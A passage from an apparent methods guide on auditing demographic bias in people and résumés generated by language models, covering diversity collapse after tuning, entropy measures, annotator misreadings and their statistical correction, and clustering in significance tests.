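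*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) computes exact answer probabilities for 15 base models and their tuned versions. Tuning concentrated the answers on a favourite number, but that number differed from model to model and wasn't predictable from the base model. A similar effect may explain why the generators in *The Personality Trap* differed so much in how many women they generated.

Stories also become less varied after post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 replies per prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, another open model. On a creative-writing task, the base model's 16 replies amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, and the finished assistants' to about 2.6. A language model acting as judge preferred the assistants' stories more than 97% of the time. Across all 15 tasks, the two finished assistants kept 38%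 and 34% of the base model's variety. Versions trained on neither example replies nor preferences kept 93%.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) blame human raters in *Verbalized Sampling*. In 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had scored as equally correct, the raters tended to find the more typical reply more helpful. If α is the strength of this preference and β the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the base model, then training changes the probabilities of equally good replies to

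p_tuned ∝ p_base^γ, where γ = 1 + α / β

Since γ is greater than 1, the effect is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If Dana's four jobs were equally good replies and γ were 2, their probabilities would be the same as at temperature 0.5. This can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo-2 had already lost accuracy after training on example replies, before any preference training.

### Two checks for concentration

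Auditors can measure concentration with two figures that van der Linden and colleagues also use. The top-1 share is the proportion of people who have the most common value. Shannon entropy takes every value into account:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of people with value i. It is 0 when everyone is the same and log₂ K when K values are equally common, so the maximum is 1 bit for two genders and 2 bits for four racial groups.

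The four women in the eight-person table were two teachers, a nurse and a shop assistant. Their top-1 share is 50%, and their entropy is

H = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits

The men are two engineers, an electrician and a truck driver. They get the same two figures as the women, although the groups have no job in common. Neither measure depends on which values are common, so neither can replace a comparison of the groups. If the auditor pools all eight people, the top-1 share falls to 25% and the entropy rises to 2.5 bits. The population looks more varied only because the generator gave women and men different jobs, so the auditor should compute both figures within each group.

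Distributions with the same top-1 share can also differ in entropy. Shares of 50%, 50%, 0% and 0% have an entropy of 1 bit, while shares of 50%, 17%, 17% and 17% have about 1.8 bits. Small samples bias the entropy downwards. For example, the entropy of four women's jobs can't exceed 2 bits, even if the generator would give women a hundred different jobs in a larger sample.

Computing these figures from the recorded covariates is safer than computing them from the wording, because a test based on vocabulary would pass a thousand differently worded stories about the same schoolteacher. In the creative-writing task of Karouzos and colleagues, the variety of phrasing in one assistant's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

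Concentration also varies by model and task. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt match, which is the sum of the squared shares (0.375 for the women's jobs). Three of their four tuned models typically gave matching survey answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as real respondents did. On programming tasks, where they scored similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the human programmers. An auditor therefore has to measure concentration for each generator and task. The auditor also has to compare the results with the real population before calling low entropy a fault, since real nurses are mostly women. Van der Linden and colleagues made that kind of comparison and found the generated workers' race too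 concentrated.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no retraining. For example, the user requests five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes a version of the prompt that specifies JSON in which each reply has a "text" and a "probability" between 0 and 1, and tells the model to sample at random from the full distribution. In creative writing, verbalized sampling made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests.

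The probabilities in verbalized sampling may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a plain request for all the answers. After 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request had covered 92.8% of the target and verbalized sampling 87.2%. With a small Llama model, the plain request covered 92.4% and verbalized sampling 93.8%. Most of the benefit seems to come from having the model write a list, which fits what Troshin and Fokkens found.

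Models can often write out a distribution accurately even when their individual draws don't follow it. On the tasks with stated probabilities, repeated single draws missed the target by 0.52 on average, while a single request for the full distribution missed by only 0.03. Prompt engineering barely improved the single draws. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a small Qwen model gave heads a probability of 67.8% for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. The best method the paper tested without further training removed only 19% of such errors.

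These techniques suit people who want a varied population. An audit measures a model's ordinary output, but the techniques are still useful as a second measurement. If a model's estimate is that 13% of nurses are men, but only 1% of the nurses it generates are men, a lack of knowledge about nursing doesn't explain the disparity.

### Lost replies and changing conditions

Some requests produce no usable person because the generator refuses, breaks the format or leaves out a fact. If a fraction m of requests fails and a share p of the remaining people has some trait, the share among all requests could be anywhere from (1 − m)p to (1 − m)p + m. van der Linden and colleagues discarded and regenerated fewer than 1% of their replies, so the losses could not have changed any overall share by more than one percentage point. Plečko checked 140 facts by hand and couldn't determine 4.9% of them from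 the stories. If the missing facts all shifted the result in the same direction, they could create or hide a small gap.

Lost replies do the most harm when the losses differ between groups. A generator might give a White man a drug habit but refuse to give a Black man one. Dropping the refusals would then remove evidence of how it treats the two. Strict formats can also lead to lost replies. *The Paradox of Robustness* could extract a decision from every free-text reply but from only 96% of the JSON ones.

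The wording of the prompt also affects how varied the answers are. On five open-ended survey tasks with four open models, the researchers who tested GPT-4o's random numbers found that rephrasing the question from call to call raised entropy by about 1.4 bits on average. Changing only superficial features such as spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. Van der Linden and colleagues used a single template, which makes their occupations comparable, but the results may not hold for other templates. Using several wordings and reporting each separately is better than pooling them, because the pooled population may be more varied than any user would see.

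Many current models also write out reasoning before they reply, and providers may hide it. This reasoning could determine a person's race and job, or steer the model away from a stereotype, before the model writes the first field. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off reasoning in their Olmo models, variety hardly changed on most tasks and rose slightly in story writing. But these models were small and hadn't been trained to answer without reasoning, so the auditor should test the effect on the actual generator.

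Finally, a provider can change a model without changing its name. If an auditor generated all the women in March and all the men in April, an update in between could look like a gap between the sexes. Alternating the groups from call to call prevents this, and repeating a small fixed batch of prompts at the start and end of the audit can reveal a change. Plečko's ten models all have public weights, so anyone can keep a copy and rerun the same version.

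A log with the following entries allows a later reader to check for each problem:

| Problem | What to record |
|---|---|
| Refusals | The full reply, the group in the prompt, the number of attempts |
| Malformed or incomplete replies | The raw text, the missing fact, why generation stopped, any replacement |
| Wording | The exact prompt, including the order of facts and permitted values |
| Hidden reasoning | The reasoning setting, its length in tokens, any text the provider shows |
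| Model updates | The full version name, the time of each call, the temperature and top-p, the repeated batch |

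## Reading the covariates out of the text

The annotator turns the collected replies into a table. Its mistakes can hide a demographic gap or create a false one, and a reader of the table cannot tell those mistakes from the generator's own behaviour.

### Ways to fill in the table

Fixed fields need no interpretation, but they can differ from the story. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to state a character's gender, race, religion and sexual orientation in the prose and again in labelled fields at the end. In a follow-up experiment, the fields and the prose gave nearly the same distributions, but for some combinations of model and attribute, the prose alone gave a usable value in only about 81% of replies.

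An auditor can write word rules for stories, such as counting "she" as a woman and taking the number after a dollar sign as the income. These rules take little compute and anyone can rerun them, but they get ordinary sentences wrong. Given "Dana's husband earns $90,000, twice her own salary", a rule that takes the first amount records her husband's income as Dana's. That mistake would probably affect women more than men, since Lucy and Bamman found more family content in stories with female main characters.

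Human coders can handle such sentences, but they are slow. With 8,192 people, ten generators and three facts to read per story, one version of Plečko's drug-use survey requires 245,760 judgements. At ten seconds each, that is about 680 hours. Coders also disagree. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) note that disagreement often comes from ambiguous text or unclear guidelines, not only from carelessness.

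A second language model can read all the replies in a few hours, so researchers commonly have it annotate them while a person checks a sample.

### One question per covariate

Plečko uses Llama 3.3 70B as the annotator and, for each story, prompts it separately about each covariate the generator had to supply. Each prompt contains the whole story, names the covariate, lists the permitted values by letter, and includes an instruction to begin the answer with a letter. For Sarah's education, the options run from A (eighth grade or less) to F (a bachelor's degree or higher). Asking separately takes three calls per story, but it prevents the annotator's answer about education from influencing its answer about income.

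A program reads the probability the annotator gives to each letter as the next token and records the value with the most probable letter. Suppose a story says that Dana "went to community college", and the annotator gives 55% to "some college, no degree" and 45% to "associate degree". If the program sampled a letter from these probabilities, Dana's recorded education would often change between readings of the same story. Taking the most probable letter removes this noise, so all the randomness in the data comes from the generator.

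The drawback is that this method codes all doubtful cases the same way. If a hundred stories used the phrase about community college, the table would show a hundred people without a degree, whereas random draws would assign a degree to about 45 of them.

### What 140 checks can show

Plečko tested the annotator by checking 140 randomly drawn pairs of one story and one covariate by hand. Excluding the 4.9% of pairs where the story left the covariate unclear, the human reader and the annotator agreed 96.4% of the time.

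The sample size comes from a standard formula. Plečko wanted to know the annotator's accuracy to within 5 percentage points. If p is the accuracy and n the number of pairs, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). Requiring this to be at most 0.05 gives

n ≥ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.05²

At 90% accuracy, the right-hand side is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025 ≈ 138.3, so 139 pairs are enough. A more accurate annotator would need fewer because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1.

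This supports a claim about average accuracy but not much else. There were only about 14 pairs per generator, and an annotator that misread one fact in ten from a particular generator would have a 23% chance of reading all 14 correctly. All the pairs came from the drug-use survey, so the check didn't cover diabetes, exercise or working hours, which the annotator had to read for the other two surveys. The average also mixes hard covariates with easy ones, such as a character's sex. Most importantly for an audit, the check didn't test whether the annotator makes more mistakes about one group than another.

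In a larger check by Zheng and colleagues, one of the researchers read 432 replies without seeing the annotator's labels or which model had written each reply. On average, 90.5% of the annotator's labels were right (its precision), and it found 94.5% of the labels that the researcher found (its recall). Only one person read the replies, so the check doesn't measure how often two careful readers would disagree.

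### How misreadings change a gap

For a yes-or-no covariate such as marijuana use, the annotator can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the chance that it records a yes when the story describes a user. Its specificity, q₀, is the chance that it records a no when the story describes a non-user. If the true share of users is θ, the recorded share is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Suppose 60% of group A and 50% of group B are users, and the annotator's sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀ are both 96% for each group. The table will show 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 59.2% for group A and 50% for group B, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 9.2. In general, equal error rates multiply the gap by Youden's J, q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 0.92 here. Such errors are usually tolerable in an audit, since they make a disparity look slightly smaller and reverse it only if the annotator does worse than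 chance.

Unequal error rates are more dangerous because they can create a gap between groups that doesn't exist in the stories. Suppose half of each group are users and specificity is 96% for both, but sensitivity is 96% for group A and 90% for group B. The table would show 50% for group A and 47% for group B, a false gap of 3 points. The annotator's overall accuracy would be 94.5%, which a check of 140 pairs couldn't distinguish from 96.4%.

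Differences in writing style could easily cause this. Sarah's story says that she "occasionally partakes in recreational activities" before it mentions marijuana. If a generator used such euphemisms mainly for women and sometimes left out the word "marijuana", the annotator would miss more of the female users than of the male users.

Generating more people doesn't help, because it makes the estimate more precise without removing its bias. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulated an analysis with labels that were 90% accurate, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

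The direct remedy is to check each group separately, but this takes more human coding. To measure the difference between sensitivities of 96% and 90% to within 5 points, an auditor needs about 198 true users from each group, and as many non-users for specificity. Few audits check that many. Zheng and colleagues instead simulated how misreadings would affect their main result, a distance from population data on a scale from 0 to 1. With one label in five wrong, the six models' scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.63, compared with 0.51 to 0.61 originally. This is reassuring for their broad conclusion, but they didn't simulate error rates that differ between groups.

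### Correcting the figures with a human-coded sample

The auditor can also use the human-coded sample to correct the shares in the table. The oldest method simply solves the equation above for the true share, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For group A in the first example, it gives (0.592 − 0.04) / 0.92 = 60%, the true share. The auditor has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from the human-coded sample, and the confidence interval should account for the uncertainty in those estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives such an interval and a way to choose the human-coded cases that makes the interval narrower.

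The formula can make things worse if the auditor uses the same error rates for both groups. In the second example, a pooled sample would put sensitivity at 93%:

| Method | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Annotator's labels | 50% | 47% | 3 points |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 51.7% | 48.3% | 3.4 points |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 50% | 50% | 0 |

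The pooled correction enlarges the false gap because it divides by J, which is less than 1. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a severe case in which a language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but the grader's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. The pooled correction put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. J was only 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each side of a comparison, along with the difference between them. An auditor can report the same figures for groups of generated people.

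The formula also requires an annotator that does better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. When J is close to zero, dividing by it turns small sampling errors into large ones.

Prediction-powered inference avoids the division. It starts from the share that human coders found in their sample and adjusts it for how the sample differs from the full set:

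θ = (human share in sample) + λ × (annotator's share in full set − annotator's share in sample)

Suppose a person codes 200 of group B's stories, chosen at random, and finds that 48% describe users. The annotator recorded 45% in the same stories and 47% in the whole group. With λ = 1, the estimate is 48 + (47 − 45) = 50%. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, here about 0.86, which gives 49.7%. If the annotator's labels are uninformative, λ falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the one from the human-coded sample alone. In Fiedler's biology test, this method with a separate sample for each model correctly identified the better model but put it 14.9 points ahead instead of 4.8.

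Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues propose, corrects the value for each person:

Ỹ = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the true value from the annotator's label and other recorded facts, and π is the probability that the auditor sends the story to a human coder. R is 1 if the story went to the coder and 0 otherwise, and Y is the coder's answer. Suppose ten similar stories are all about non-users, but the prediction for each is wrongly 0.9. The auditor sends one in ten to a coder. The nine uncoded stories keep the value 0.9 and add up to 8.1. The coded one gets 0.9 + 10 × (0 − 0.9) = −8.1. That value makes no sense for one person, but the ten values add up to zero, the correct number of users.

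The corrected values can go into a regression, so the method suits an auditor who wants to compare graduates with graduates. The auditor can also have people code a larger share of a small group or of doubtful stories, as long as every story has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. But in this form the method corrects only the outcome. If the annotator also mislabels education, the graduates being compared will still include some people without degrees.

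All these corrections assume the human coder is right. Chew and Williams relax this assumption for the common case where ordinary coders label a sample and an expert reviews part of it. They use the expert's decisions to correct the coders' labels, then use those to correct the machine's. In their experiments, this cut the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, provided the coders' labels contained useful information. The expert must also review some cases where the coders agree, because two coders can make the same mistake.

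The true value of a generated person's covariate is whatever a careful reader would take from the text under the auditor's coding rules, because there is no real Sarah whose marijuana use could be checked to settle a disagreement. The auditor therefore has to specify in those rules, for instance, whether "went to community college" implies a degree.

### Facts that the text leaves out

Some stories never state the fact the auditor wants, so Zheng and colleagues report a mapped-output rate for their benchmark, AP-Bench. This is the share of replies in which the annotator finds explicit evidence of an attribute and can match it to a category in the population data. When the prompt didn't ask for race, religion or sexual orientation, the median rate was zero for all six models. Gender was almost always clear, partly because pronouns counted as evidence. When the prompt asked for all four attributes,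 the median rates rose to between 80% and 100%.

The rate of usable labels can be low even when the text states the attribute. Claude Sonnet 5 produced no usable race label in 28.7% of its replies to prompts that asked for one, but nearly all of those replies stated a race or ethnicity in wording that didn't fit the census categories the researchers had chosen. Claude's distance from the population data ranges from 0.50 to 0.61, depending on how the missing labels are filled in. For GPT-5.6, which had fewer missing labels, it ranges only from 0.54 to 0.57.

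Missing facts can create a gap between groups if the generator omits them more often for one group. Suppose it writes one story each about 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and describes 500 people in each group as marijuana users. It describes another 400 men and 250 women as non-users, and doesn't mention marijuana in the remaining stories. If the auditor drops those remaining stories, the share of users is 500 out of 900 for men (55.6%) and 500 out of 750 for women (66.7%). The auditor would then find an 11-point gap, although the generator described equal numbers of male and female users.

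The auditor should report how often each group's stories mention a user, a non-user or neither, because the silent stories have no hidden true answer. An auditor who needs a single gap can calculate its limits, as with lost replies. The lower limit counts all the women's silent stories as non-users and all the men's as users, and the upper limit does the reverse. In this example, the women's share could be anywhere from 10 points below the men's to 25 points above it.

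Plečko's annotator has no "not stated" option, so it has to choose a value even when the text gives none. If the 4.9% of facts that were inconclusive had all belonged to one of two equally large groups, the annotator would have been guessing almost 10% of that group's data. Adding a "not stated" option would be easy, and the auditor could then compare how often the annotator chooses it for each group.

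### Annotators that guess

An annotator forced to guess will probably rely on the associations the auditor is trying to measure. If a story says only that a character works at a hospital, the annotator might record Dana as a nurse and Daniel as a doctor. The table would then show a gap in occupations that came entirely from the annotator.

Race is especially easy to annotate wrongly because names suggest it. Suppose the prompt supplies the name Lakisha and the auditor wants to know which race the generator gives the character. If the annotator records "Black" because of the name, the auditor learns nothing about the generator, since the name came from the prompt.

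Zheng and colleagues try to prevent this with strict rules. Their annotator must quote the exact words that support each label, and those words must be about the main character. If Lin is the main character and interviews Omar, who says he is Buddhist, Lin's religion stays blank. The annotator also can't infer race or religion from a name, an occupation, a country, clothing or food. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the story, but not that they justify the label. Even these rules let the annotator infer sexual orientation from a partner's gender in some cases, although the researchers acknowledge that a woman with a wife may be bisexual. That rule supplied 748 labels when prompts didn't ask about orientation and 25 when they did.

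Plečko's design has a further risk because the annotator, Llama 3.3 70B, is also one of the ten generators under audit. When it annotates its own stories, it may fill gaps with the same stereotypes it used to write them, and the result will look consistent. An annotator from another developer is safer but may still share the generator's biases. In Plečko's results, the two models with the most similar biases, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, came from different companies.

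An auditor can test whether the annotator is guessing from names and pronouns by swapping only those in a few hundred finished stories and running the annotator again. The education and income labels should stay the same, because the text about them hasn't changed. If they change, the auditor can remove names and pronouns before annotating those covariates. The test takes little effort and detects group differences that a check of average accuracy would miss.

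### Words and themes that nobody listed

A table contains only the columns the auditor thought to include. To find other differences, researchers compare the words in the texts. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for racial identities, using 1,512 generated people and 126 real ones.

The researchers asked the real participants six open questions, such as "Please describe your average day." They then had three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, play a counterpart of each participant and answer the same questions. The prompts described the participant at four levels of detail, from race alone to a profile that also included age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. With 126 participants, three models and four levels, this produced 1,512 personas and 9,072 answers.

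To find a group's distinctive words, the researchers compared each word's odds in that group's texts with its odds in a reference group's texts:

δ = (log O₁ − log O₂) / √(1/(c₁ + p) + 1/(c₂ + p))

where Oᵢ = (cᵢ + p) / (Nᵢ − cᵢ + P − p). Here c₁ and c₂ are the word's counts in the two groups, N₁ and N₂ are the groups' total word counts, and p and P are the corresponding figures for the whole collection. The researchers treated a word as distinctive if δ was above 1.96 or below −1.96.

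Suppose the collection contains only two groups, with 10,000 words each. If "heritage" appears 60 times in one and 10 times in the other, δ is about 3.4, so the word is distinctive. If "kimchi" appears three times in one and never in the other, δ is only about 1, because three uses are weak evidence. But the formula treats every use of a word as separate evidence, even though one persona who loves jazz may mention it five times, so it is useful to also count the personas who use each word.

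The distinctive words in the generated Black personas included "atlanta", "jazz", "justice" and "resilience". The Hispanic personas had "abuela", "salsa" and "arroz", the Asian ones "immigrant" and "kimchi", and the American Indian ones "ancestor", "elders" and "wisdom". The White personas had "hiking", "town" and "husband". Real Black participants' distinctive words included "skills", "analytical", "career" and "tech".

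The comparison with real people is weaker than it looks, because the prompts told the models which race to portray, while the participants were only asked to describe themselves. That could explain why words such as "black" and "asian" rank so high in the generated texts, but it doesn't explain "abuela" or "kimchi", which weren't in the prompt. The words "math" and "anime" distinguished the real Asian participants, so a distinctive word isn't always a stereotype imposed by a model. Each of the five main groups had only 21 to 28 real people, so a few people with a shared interest could have put a word on the list.

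*The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compares generated personas with human-written ones that were also invented, which makes the comparison closer in one respect. People could tell ten human-written personas from ten generated ones, and they found the generated ones more positive and more stereotypical. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also found that generated personas were more positive. On a scale from −1 to 1, the generated Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and the human texts 0.48.

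To measure how much the people within a group differ from each other, which word lists don't show, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaged the distances between answers. With only race in the prompt, White personas scored 1.68 for diversity, while Asian and American Indian personas scored 1.11 and 1.10. The real groups all scored between 1.86 and 1.97. The models made the people in every group more alike than real people are, and this effect was much stronger for most minority groups than for White people. The published scores are presumably on a doubled scale, because an average distance of this kind can't rise much above 1 in a large group, but that doesn't affect the comparison.

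An auditor can turn a discovery like this into an ordinary covariate. If "resilience" stands out, the auditor can add a column for whether the person overcomes hardship, write a coding rule for it and have the annotator apply it to a fresh set of stories. Fresh stories are needed because the original ones suggested the theme, so the difference between groups is probably larger in them than it would be in another sample.

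## Measuring the gap between groups

Once every generated person is a row in a table, an auditor can calculate a gap between groups with one subtraction. Judging how far to trust the result is harder, because the auditor can generate as many people as the budget allows, but the extra people may add very little information. A large experiment with résumés illustrates both the calculation and the judgment.

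### The résumé experiment

For *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés in June 2024. Each prompt gave a name and one of 54 occupations, and asked for a date of birth, a graduation date, the years of relevant experience and a list of skills. They used four female and four male names from each of four ethnic groups, and ran every combination of name and occupation 20 times.

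On average, the women were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of experience. The researchers also ran two control conditions of 2,700 résumés each. In the first, the prompt gave no name or sex. Applicants with female names were younger than the applicants in this control, and those with male names were older. In the second, the prompt again gave neither, but the model had to choose and state the applicant's sex. The men were again older, by 1.3 years, and this result doesn't depend on the researchers' list of names.

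In a second phase, GPT-4o mini scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and the advantage of age was larger for men by 0.04 points per year, or 1.2 points over 30 years, a small difference on this scale. Young women scored higher than young men. Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* reports that older men got the highest ratings even when their résumés came from the same initial information as the women's. The prompts differed only in the name, but the résumés they produced differed in other ways too, so the scores could reflect the text as well as the applicant's sex. One model's scores also can't be assumed to hold for another, since *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 favoured male candidates and most later models favoured female ones.

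The names came from an earlier, much smaller study. In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for ten résumés per name without specifying an occupation, and coded all 320 by hand. Women's résumés showed about 16 months less experience than men's. This gap applies to the baseline group, apparently White applicants, because a separate regression term for Asian women cancelled it. Since both studies used the same names, any peculiarity of those names could affect both sets of results.

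### Controlling for a name that has only one sex

Guilbeault and colleagues estimated the three gaps with a linear regression that "controlled" for occupation and name. Controlling for occupation is straightforward because every occupation has female and male applicants, but controlling for name is less straightforward because each name belongs to only one sex.

The usual way to control for names is with fixed effects, which give each name its own adjustment. These 32 adjustments can already account for any difference between the female and male names, so the data can't determine a separate effect of sex. Statistical software often drops one of the variables and continues. The coefficient labelled "male" may then compare just one male name with one female name.

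Guilbeault and colleagues don't explain in their Methods section how they dealt with this problem. They may have adjusted for something else about the names, such as ethnicity. The uncertainty around the gap is probably a bigger concern than its size, because every name has the same number of résumés in every occupation, so a plain difference between the averages for women and men would need no adjustment. The problem doesn't affect the result about scores, since each name has résumés with different ages and the regression can compare the effect of age within female names and within male names.

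Armstrong and colleagues treated the name as a random effect instead. This approach assumes the names are a sample from a larger pool, estimates how much names of the same sex differ from each other, and widens the margin of error accordingly. A simpler solution is to average over the 1,080 résumés for each name and compare the 16 female averages with the 16 male ones.

### P-values and the size of the sample

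Guilbeault and colleagues report a p-value of about 7 × 10⁻⁹³ for the age gap. A p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. The reported value matches a test that treats all 34,560 résumés as independent.

A test based on names can't produce a p-value that small. There are 601,080,390 ways to choose which 16 of the 32 names to call female. Even if every female name had a lower average age than every male name, random relabelling would produce a split that extreme, in either direction, about once in 300 million tries, which gives a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁹.

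The auditor also controls the p-value through the number of repeats. The test statistic t is the gap divided by its standard error, which is the typical error from random sampling. If the draws are independent, t grows with the square root of the sample size. With 20 repeats per combination, the age gap had a t of 20.5. With one repeat, t would have been about 4.6, and with 100 repeats about 46, although the generator would have treated women the same way in each case. With 20 repeats, an age gap of eight weeks would have been statistically significant. The size of the gap, 1.6 years, is therefore more informative than the p-value.

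Each person who answers a survey has lived a different life. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that repeated replies to one prompt may be independent draws from a model's output, but they aren't independent in the way that different human participants are. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends planning the sample around the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts, rather than the number of replies.

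### Résumés that share a name

If GPT-4o mini tends to make one particular woman's name a little older than the others, all 1,080 of her résumés will share that tendency. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strong such tendencies are. It is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between names. With m résumés per name, the design effect is

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

and dividing the number of résumés by it gives the effective sample size. Suppose ρ is only 0.01. If ages typically vary by seven years, this means that the averages for names of the same sex typically vary by about 0.7 years. Then

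DEFF = 1 + 1,079 × 0.01 ≈ 11.8

and the 17,280 résumés for each sex carry as much information as about 1,470 independent ones.

The standard errors grow by the square root of 11.8, or about 3.4. Assuming that the published figures treat the résumés as independent, the results would change as follows:

| Gap | Published t | t if ρ = 0.01 | Highest ρ at which the gap stays significant |
|---|---|---|---|
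| Age, 1.6 years | 20.5 | 6.0 | 0.093 |
| Graduation, 1.3 years | 12.5 | 3.6 | 0.034 |
| Experience, 0.92 years | 5.4 | 1.6 | 0.006 |

With 32 names, t has to reach about 2.04 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The age gap would still be significant with quite large differences between names, but even small differences might make the experience gap non-significant. Anyone with the published data could calculate the actual ρ.

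More repeats would help very little. Running every combination 200 times would raise the effective sample to only about 1,590 per sex, and the limit for any number of repeats is 16 / 0.01 = 1,600. Doubling the names and halving the repeats instead would raise it to about 2,700 without adding runs. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses a suitable set of 320 first names, with 40 for each combination of race and gender.

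Correlations can be well above 0.01. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Gemini models flatter their users, put 350 prompts to several models under several conditions and collected 8,830 responses. The intraclass correlation within a prompt was 0.171, so the responses carried only as much information as about 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. Sharing a name may produce less correlation than sharing a prompt. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), an experiment that sent applications under 76 first names to real employers, found no significant differences in response rates between names within the same group. But a name could influence a generated life in more ways, because the generator writes the whole life, while an employer only decides whether to respond.

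Standard errors that allow for clustering tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. Thirty-two names is also below the minimum, so comparing the averages for each name is safer.

Clustering can affect other measures of a gap too. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined 30 real applicant profiles with 40 German and Turkish names and had five models write German résumés. They set every applicant's age to 40 and kept each profile's qualifications the same under every name. They then removed the names and the gendered forms of words, and trained a classifier that could reliably tell from the remaining text whether the name had been male or female. They tested it on new profiles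 but with the same names, so it may have learned some wording associated with particular names rather than with men or women in general.

### Occupations, wording and time

Whether names count as clusters depends on the question. An auditor can treat the repeats as independent when asking only how GPT-4o mini treats these 32 names, but not when asking how it treats women's names in general. Most readers will take a reported sex gap as a claim about names in general.

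The average gap also depends on which occupations are included. The list in Guilbeault and colleagues includes harpists, clarinetists, astrophysicists and fashion models, and each occupation counts equally in the average. Millions of résumés for ordinary jobs could show a different gap. An auditor can check how much the result depends on the list by calculating the gap for each occupation and comparing the results. If a few occupations account for most of the gap, the average describes few applicants well.

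The wording of the main prompt is harder to deal with because the researchers used only one, so they can't tell how much the gap would vary with others. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) uses the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for the general mistake of testing one version of a task and assuming that the incidental choices make no difference. In its example, a model's success at counting a word in a list depended on how the request was phrased. Armstrong and colleagues saw something similar when they had GPT-3.5 score real résumés with different names attached. White names got significantly higher scores when the prompt asked for a rating, but not when it asked how likely the model was to hire the candidate.

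A standard error also doesn't account for later changes to the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide whether to invest in startups and found that they invested more when the founder had attended an elite university. When he repeated the test a year later with the one model still available under the same name, the effect was about four fifths of its original size.

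### Gaps in shares

For a yes-or-no covariate, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people. For the 25-point gap in degrees in the eight-person table, the standard error is 33 points, so the table is no evidence that the generator favours women.

Suppose that 30% of the women and 25% of the men in a sample the size of the one in the résumé experiment have a master's degree. With 17,280 independent people in each group, the standard error of the 5-point gap is 0.48 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.1 to 5.9 points. With an effective sample of about 1,470 per group, the interval runs from 1.8 to 8.2 points. The auditor could still conclude that a larger share of women have master's degrees, but not that the gap is close to 5 points.

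### Many comparisons

An audit usually tests many gaps. Four racial groups form six pairs, so comparing each pair on twelve covariates takes 72 tests. If the generator treated all the groups alike, an average of 3.6 of those tests would still be significant at the 5% level.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 / 72, the next with 0.05 / 71 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Both methods keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It compares the p-value in position k of the sorted list with 0.05 × k / 72, finds the last one that passes, and counts every result up to and including that one as a finding.

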